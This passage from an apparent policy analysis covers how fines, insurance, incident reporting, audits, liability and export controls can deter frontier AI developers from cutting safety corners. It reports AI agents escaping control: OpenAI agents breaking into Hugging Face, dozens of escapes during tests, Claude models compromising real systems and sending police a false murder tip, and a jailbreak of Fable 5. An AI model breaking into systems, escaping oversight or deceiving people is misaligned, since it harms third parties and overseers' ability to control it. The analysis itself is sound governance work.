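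Trout was somewhat surprised to conclude that lack of money is not the main reason to expect too little caution. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. The leaders of these companies describe advanced AI as something that will decide humanity's future, and a startup that loses money every year may not survive falling behind. In Becker's terms, *G* is then far larger than a few days of revenue, and no realistic fine exceeds it. This part of Trout's argument rests on what executives say and an intuition about how they would act, but it is consistent with the competitive pressure on voluntary promises.

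A penalty can also come too late to matter. Courts can order compensation after an oil spill or a data leak, but money can't undo an accident that kills many people, and a company that expects to collapse in the same disaster has no reason to fear a fine. For harms of this kind, the state has to penalize an earlier step that it can observe, such as skipping a test.

The state may also hesitate to impose a penalty that would bankrupt a company it depends on. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug cartels launder money, and American prosecutors settled for $1.9 billion instead of seeking a conviction. A few months later the attorney general, Eric Holder, told the Senate that some banks had become so large that the possible damage to the economy made them difficult to prosecute. Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly treat frontier AI as critical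 to the economy and national security. A developer that expects leniency or a rescue will take the threat of a penalty less seriously. Trout's evidence on rescues is mixed, though. The companies behind the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 relied on government emergency services but seem to have received little lasting charity, and public anger after an AI disaster could bring harsher rules instead of a bailout.

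### Insurance as a private regulator

Insurance could make a company pay some of the cost of an accident beforehand, through its premium. An insurer with a lot of money at stake also has reason to inspect its client and demand precautions. But insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency of insured people and companies to take less care because someone else will pay. Trout asks when the insurer's inspections reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

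Trout would require only the few leading frontier AI developers to carry insurance, and only against specific catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because Google or Microsoft would then just be insuring itself. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would have to make insurance companies share the risk. A mutual could inspect its members, as the nuclear industry's safety body did, and fund safety research that no single developer wants to pay for.

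Trout expects much less from a broad mandate with policy limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete on price, wait to learn the risks from claims, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

There are good reasons for doubt about the stronger version too. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cybersecurity insurance, argue that insurers will struggle to tell a safe AI company from a dangerous one. Trout accepts that the problem is serious but replies that a government agency would face it as well. Trout also concedes that if developers owe compensation only for falling below industry standards, a single insurer has a reason to keep those standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless. (Trout works for a company that insures AI products, although it did not fund the research.)

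Insurance would not cover the largest disasters. American law limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that this gets money to victims quickly but can leave some of the damage uncompensated.

### What deters companies in practice

Research on companies suggests that a higher fine and a higher chance of paying it are not interchangeable, although Becker's formula treats them as if they were. Sally Simpson, Melissa Rorie and colleagues reviewed decades of studies for *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014) and found little sign that a new law or a punishment reduces offending by itself. The results for inspections were uneven but somewhat better. The clearest effects came from combining measures, such as inspections with penalties and advice on how to comply. The underlying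 studies varied widely in quality, and none concerned anything like frontier AI.

Some of the stronger evidence on inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety agency picks some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. This allows a fair comparison with similar employers that it didn't pick. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson made that comparison in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) and found that injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. However, a missing AI test is harder for an inspector to spot than a missing guard rail.

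In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated *p* for fraud at large American companies and concluded that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. They compared how much fraud came to light at other companies and at former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse in 2002 brought its clients under much closer scrutiny. If OpenAI faced the same odds of detection, the $1.5 billion fine in the example would have an expected cost of $500 million at most, less than the $600 million gain.

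Damage to a company's reputation can add to the formal penalty, but how much it adds depends on who gets hurt. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found that companies that falsified their accounts lost over seven times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. For companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff and colleagues found almost no such loss, probably because the victims were neighbours rather than customers or investors. Trout makes a similar distinction for AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the company.

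### Incident reports and their deadlines

The most common way for recent AI laws to raise *p* is to make developers report their own accidents. The deadlines differ widely:

| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | 72 hours after learning of a critical safety incident |
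| European Union (code of practice) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| China (general cybersecurity rules) | 4 hours for most network operators after a relatively major incident; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

The EU's AI Act itself requires reports only "without undue delay", and the numbers of days come from the code of practice.

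The AI deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a developer can avoid missing them by not looking for incidents. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if it involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly analysis. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

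Developers send these reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a confidential channel for them and for the summaries of risks from internal use. The statute's text at CounselStack exempts the reports from California's public records law. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to give details, but it also prevents competitors, customers and journalists from checking the reports against what they know.

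### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

These rules faced a test within seven months of SB 53 taking effect, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in began on the weekend of 11 July 2026 and lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

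Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but did not name the source. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already started containing it when the two companies made contact. The state attorneys general, however, wrote that OpenAI had failed to notice the activity.

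OpenAI probably had no duty to report the incident under SB 53. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, found it "far from clear" whether the incident would trigger reporting under the California, New York or Illinois laws. Nobody had died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches in the EU's code seems to fit best, and whether ten days was too long would depend on when OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible.

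OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the act (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). A lower threshold would have covered this incident, but the state would also have many more reports to sort through. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat how to sort them as one of the main choices California still has to make, and argue that the state needs more information on serious incidents than it now gets.

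California learned more by demanding documents. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, under consumer protection and public nuisance law rather than SB 53. According to Xinhua's summary, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's investigators about more than 80 cases where agents had escaped its control in tests, and that it had made only 27 of them public, a third at most.

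Even under subpoena, a company may not disclose everything. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered largely with public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for something every major developer had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

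The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted each misled user as a violation, the total would be far larger. Bonta also wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter more than the penalty.

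### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic had evidence of several incidents in its own records without knowing it. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had compromised real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It published them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents, Anthropic found a batch of records that the search had missed. The batch contained a fourth case, from January, as SecurityWeek reported.

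The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). All five discoveries followed an event outside Anthropic, whether a competitor's disclosure, an investigation or a test.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police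 say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Press reports described the delay in detecting and reporting the tip as two months, but it lasted 81 days, from 18 July to 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. A false tip that hurt nobody falls far below California's threshold, so the state's 15-day deadline did not apply here either.

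Both companies published what they found, and Bonta used OpenAI's admissions in his lawsuit. Heavy penalties can therefore backfire, since a company that expects a lawsuit has less reason to search its records or publish the results. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, proposes a solution. A company that reports its own violation pays slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. With a $1.5 billion fine and *p* at 0.4, that would be just under $600 million. Reporting is then cheaper than staying silent, and breaking the rule still costs about as much as before. American aviation is more generous to pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system.

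### Auditors, inspectors and employees

An outside auditor can find what a company has overlooked or would prefer not to report. Kierans and colleagues cite aviation software as a model, because its developers must document every stage of their work so regulators can trace and check it. But it matters who pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Under the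 White House accord, each AI developer hires its own auditor, which is closer to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The state could also license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to check whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. SB 813, a Californian bill of 2025, proposed something similar. The state could set the goals and leave the technical work to specialists whose salaries it couldn't match. But if several auditors competed for the same few developers, each would be tempted to offer an easier inspection, so the scheme depends on the state being willing to withdraw licences.

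Government inspectors could also work inside the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. An inspector with access to a developer's test records might notice a skipped test within days, which would raise *p* and let regulators issue a stop order before the developer had made most of its gain. The drawbacks are that inspectors would see trade secrets and might grow too close to the people they inspect. SB 53 does not provide for such inspectors.

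Without them, detection depends largely on employees. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees whom the act protects from retaliation. An engineer outside the risk team who noticed that a test had not been run would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

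Money may encourage employees more than protection does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of the fraud cases in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The difference is probably due to a law that gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. The law often applies in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. SB 53 offers no reward, and a share of its fines would not be worth much to the people who know most. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers up to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. At that rate, a $1 million fine would bring $300,000 to an engineer who might lose a career and company shares worth far more.

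## Fines and lawsuits under United States law

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier developers, so the fine of up to $1 million in California's SB 53 is one of the few American penalties aimed specifically at them. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53. Developers must also obey older, broader laws against misleading customers and carelessly harming people, and the main state lawsuits of 2026 rely on those laws.

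### Three states with similar laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have faced a penalty of 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $500 million, the first penalty could have reached $50 million.

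New York also reduced its penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths. A first violation now costs a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended text also omits the attorney general's power to ask a court to block a dangerous release.

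Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
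| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

New York and Illinois use California's definition of a large frontier developer, with the same thresholds for training compute and revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, including publishing basic facts about each new model and not lying about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a start-up below the revenue threshold could ignore those duties without risking a fine under these acts.

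According to the text archived by AGORA, a large developer violates the California act if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. New York uses the same list, and Illinois adds failing to have the audit done. None of the acts defines what counts as a single violation, so an attorney general could try to count each missing document or each model separately. If one breach counted once in every state, and the developer had broken each state's law before, the three maximum penalties would total $7 million, a little over an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

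New York has done more than California to pay for supervision. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services and charges its costs to the large developers. The office can write rules and may add reporting requirements, so New York can tighten some duties without passing another law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. After a hearing, the office can itself penalise a developer that has not filed, but only at $1,000 a day.

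The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version from before final passage, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. These rules remove some of the pressure on the auditor to please the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor also checks only whether the developer has followed the act and its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate.

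Private citizens can't sue for penalties under any of the three acts. But California lets employees who work on these risks sue over retaliation, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. If such an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### When a company's own promise becomes the rule

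SB 53 lets California fine a developer for breaking a rule the developer wrote, which is the act's most unusual feature. The developer's framework has to cover ten topics, including the protection of model weights and the risks from internal use, but the act leaves the substance of each to the company.

There is a good case for SB 53's approach. Singer and colleagues describe the law as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which regulating early may lock in bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Because developers hold most of the expertise, California lets them design the safeguards and collects evidence for later laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

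The drawback is that a company that promises more has more ways to break the law. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model until outside biologists have tested the safeguards, and another writes that it "may consider" outside testing. Both then release a model after the same in-house test. California could fine the first developer but not the second, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the vaguer wording.

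SB 53 also lets a developer lower its standards later, since it can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that OpenAI's alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The strength of this incentive in practice is unclear. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and there is no public evidence that the act influenced the decision. A $1 million fine is a weak reason for a company of that size to rewrite its safety policy. The risk of lawsuits under other laws may be a stronger reason, because a broken promise can be used as evidence in them.

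More demanding requirements for the framework would reduce the problem. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them only to describe how they approach it. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place", provided legislators fix the bill's technical faults.

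### No known case under SB 53

California does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 in the act's first eleven months. The best-known complaint is still the Midas Project's, about GPT-5.3-Codex. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the Hugging Face break-in fell below the act's reporting threshold. Pho also reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and a stricter bill, now says Newsom should have signed the stricter one. New York and Illinois can't enforce the main duties in their laws before 2027.

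The lack of cases could mean that companies are complying, or equally that outsiders cannot see the breaches. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been active under other laws. On 16 January 2026 he demanded that xAI stop the creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images of real people, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). He had opened an investigation into the company's model Grok earlier that week. In February Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

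### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. If a developer advertised a safety test it had never run, that claim could be deceptive, and the FTC would not have to show that the model was dangerous. It would be much harder for the FTC to act against a company that said nothing about testing.

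The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money in court.

Orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to delete models could hurt a developer more than a fine. In 2021 the FTC accused Everalbum, a photo storage app company, of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their pictures. Everalbum had to destroy the models it had built with those pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition system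 had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology and had to delete its images and the algorithms derived from them.

Having to delete a model could cost a frontier developer hundreds of millions of dollars in training expenses. But these deletion orders came from settlements, so no court had to decide whether deletion was justified. In the Everalbum and WW cases, the companies had also allegedly built their models from data they had no right to use. A developer that lied about a test may have trained its model lawfully, and a judge could well find that correcting the claim or running the test is enough. The Rite Aid case is closer to that situation, since the FTC objected to how the company used the system.

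The Federal Trade Commission has become less willing to restrain AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in response to the Trump administration's AI policy.

### Consumer-protection suits by the states

State attorneys general have similar powers over deceptive practices and have used them against OpenAI. Florida's civil suit accuses the company and Sam Altman of deception about ChatGPT's risks, and California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in also relies partly on consumer-protection law.

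An attorney general can bring such a case even if there has been no catastrophe, the company has no safety framework and its model is below a compute threshold. The penalties can also add up faster. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would total $1 million, the largest single fine under SB 53. A court can also order the company to change its practices.

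These laws are a poor fit for dangers that don't involve customers. A person who asks ChatGPT for medical advice relies on what OpenAI has said about it, but the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have read anything from the developer. California addressed this in the Hugging Face case partly by adding a claim of public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers unreasonable interference with the public's rights. The suit is only weeks old, and no court has ruled on the claim.

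### Negligence

A person injured by an AI system can sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for harm. The usual claim is negligence, for which the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this already exposes developers to considerable liability. One of their examples resembles the Hugging Face break-in, which happened two years later. In it, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company could be liable for containing the worm badly.

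Safety frameworks and the new state laws could help victims in court. Judges often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence and give weight to common industry practice. If most developers test for biological risks before release, a company that doesn't will have trouble arguing that its conduct was reasonable. All three state acts leave such claims intact, so a developer that breaks its own framework could pay far more in damages to victims than in fines to the state.

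Proving what caused the harm is difficult. If a criminal uses an AI tool to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. If the victim does identify the developer, the developer can blame the criminal. Courts generally accept that defence when the misuse was unforeseeable, but this is harder to argue when the industry itself has publicly warned of misuse. Some courts have nevertheless protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable crimes, and states could divide over AI in the same way.

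Tort cases are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most viable claims settle before a court makes new law. They would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they recommend using both. A jury can consider a precaution that no regulator had thought of, and an industry would find it harder to capture many courts than one agency.

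### The case for strict liability

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under this rule, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that courts should also apply the rule to developing frontier AI (Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*).

His main complaint about negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk in such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have released the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, following best practice may not prevent harm.

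In a hypothetical case, a model has passed every standard test but still has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, or $100 million on average. Waiting three months for better safeguards would remove the risk and cost the developer $60 million. Under negligence, the developer would probably owe nothing after an accident, so it releases the model now. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it waits, because $60 million is less than the $100 million it would owe on average.

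Critics say that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that it slows a release only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. In the example, a developer that stood to lose $300 million by waiting would still release the model. But this reply works only if developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. If the three-month delay cost the developer $60 million and cost other people $200 million by slowing medical research, waiting would cost $260 million to avoid $100 million of harm. Strict liability would still make the developer wait. The strength of the critics' objection depends on the size of these spillovers, which nobody has measured well for frontier models.

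Weil also concedes that developers might move to places with weaker rules. They would still be liable for injuries in countries with stricter rules, but victims could struggle to collect from a company with no assets there.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Even under strict liability, a company can't pay for a large enough catastrophe. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have become an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the danger the developer created.

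Let *H* be the harm from a catastrophe, *L* the most that a company could pay, and *n* the number of near misses expected for each catastrophe. A court can't collect the remaining *H* − *L* after the catastrophe, so it would have to recover that amount from the near misses, at

*D* = (*H* − *L*)/*n*

in each. The company can't pay more than *L* for a near miss either, so the method works only for harms up to about (*n* + 1)*L*. With an *L* of $20 billion and 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the limit is about $20 trillion, more than covid-19 cost the United States. With ten near misses, it is $220 billion. Weil draws the same conclusion, that the proposal depends on warnings being much more common than disasters. An AI system that hid its intentions until it could do serious damage would give few of them.

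American law on punitive damages is another obstacle to Weil's method. Courts normally reserve these damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For a near miss that did $5 million of damage, that suggests a limit of less than $50 million. If there were 1,000 near misses for each $16 trillion catastrophe, Weil's method would call for about $16 billion. Courts would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done.

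### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill the advocacy group published in July, would establish strict liability by statute. This liability would apply when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over twelve months. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and attorneys general could also sue.

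Under the bill, a developer could not escape liability by arguing that its model had acted on its own, or use contracts to pass the cost to customers. If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. A company that released its model weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. Universities, end users and businesses that only deploy the model would be exempt.

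The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove it, but they would still have to trace the harm to a particular model. The bill's high threshold also limits it to disasters, for which companies are least able to pay. Smaller accidents would stay under the existing rules, even though damages for them are easier to collect and could serve as a warning. The bill would almost certainly not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

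### The federal attempt to displace state laws

The Trump administration wants one light national standard for AI in place of different state laws. After Republican legislators failed in 2025 to attach a ban on state AI regulation to larger bills, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, set out what it told federal agencies to do:

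- The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and restrict some broadband funding for states with burdensome ones.
- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no such law or agreed not to enforce it.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, and the FTC was to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs.

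An executive order can't repeal a state law; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The task force could argue that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. This argument looks weak against SB 53, which treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although most of the affected farms were elsewhere. An argument based on free speech may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a California law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate certain content was probably unconstitutional, and SB 53 also requires companies to publish reports.

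The funding conditions could work without a court victory. If a state agreed not to enforce its law, companies would no longer have to fear it, even though it had not been repealed.

Trump's order has not so far displaced any of the three frontier laws, and the task force does not appear to have publicly sued over them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued the order, and Illinois passed its stronger act the following summer. Bonta has warned Congress against taking exclusive control of AI regulation, citing its past gridlock on data protection and AI.

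Congress could still override state AI laws, which the order can't do. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. As described, it would threaten much of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but suits under consumer-protection and negligence law would probably survive because those laws apply to every business.

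## United States government orders to withdraw or delay a model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The department relied on export-control law, which limits what American companies may send abroad. Both models were offline within hours, whereas California took four months to sue after the Hugging Face break-in. But Commerce published no standard, held no hearing and gave no public explanation. Members of both parties have since proposed laws that would set conditions for such orders.

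### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that invited developers to show new models to the government before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The model was in the same class as Mythos, but its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

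On 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the order, which required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

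Commerce had sent an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce had never issued one this broad. It keeps the letters secret, but Bloomberg published this one four days later.

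Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it immediately, and the penalties help explain why. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil penalties of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and prison for wilful violations. If Commerce had treated each foreign customer's access as a separate export, the fines could have added up very quickly.

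Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

Anthropic had not broken any rule, so the order was purely preventive. When the order came, Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, and nearly all the money Anthropic could make from it was still to come. In Becker's terms, *s* was close to 1, which is when a stop order costs a company most.

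### The dispute over the flaw

The government and Anthropic agree that someone found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagree about how dangerous it was. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that the administration resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

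Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said that the government already knew about these vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

If Anthropic is right, taking Fable 5 off the market did little for security, because an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. But the concern that reached the government, according to Mayer Brown's account of public reports, was that users could access the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them. Comparing the few minor vulnerabilities found in one test would not settle that concern, because they don't show the most that the jailbreak could unlock.

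Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests them.

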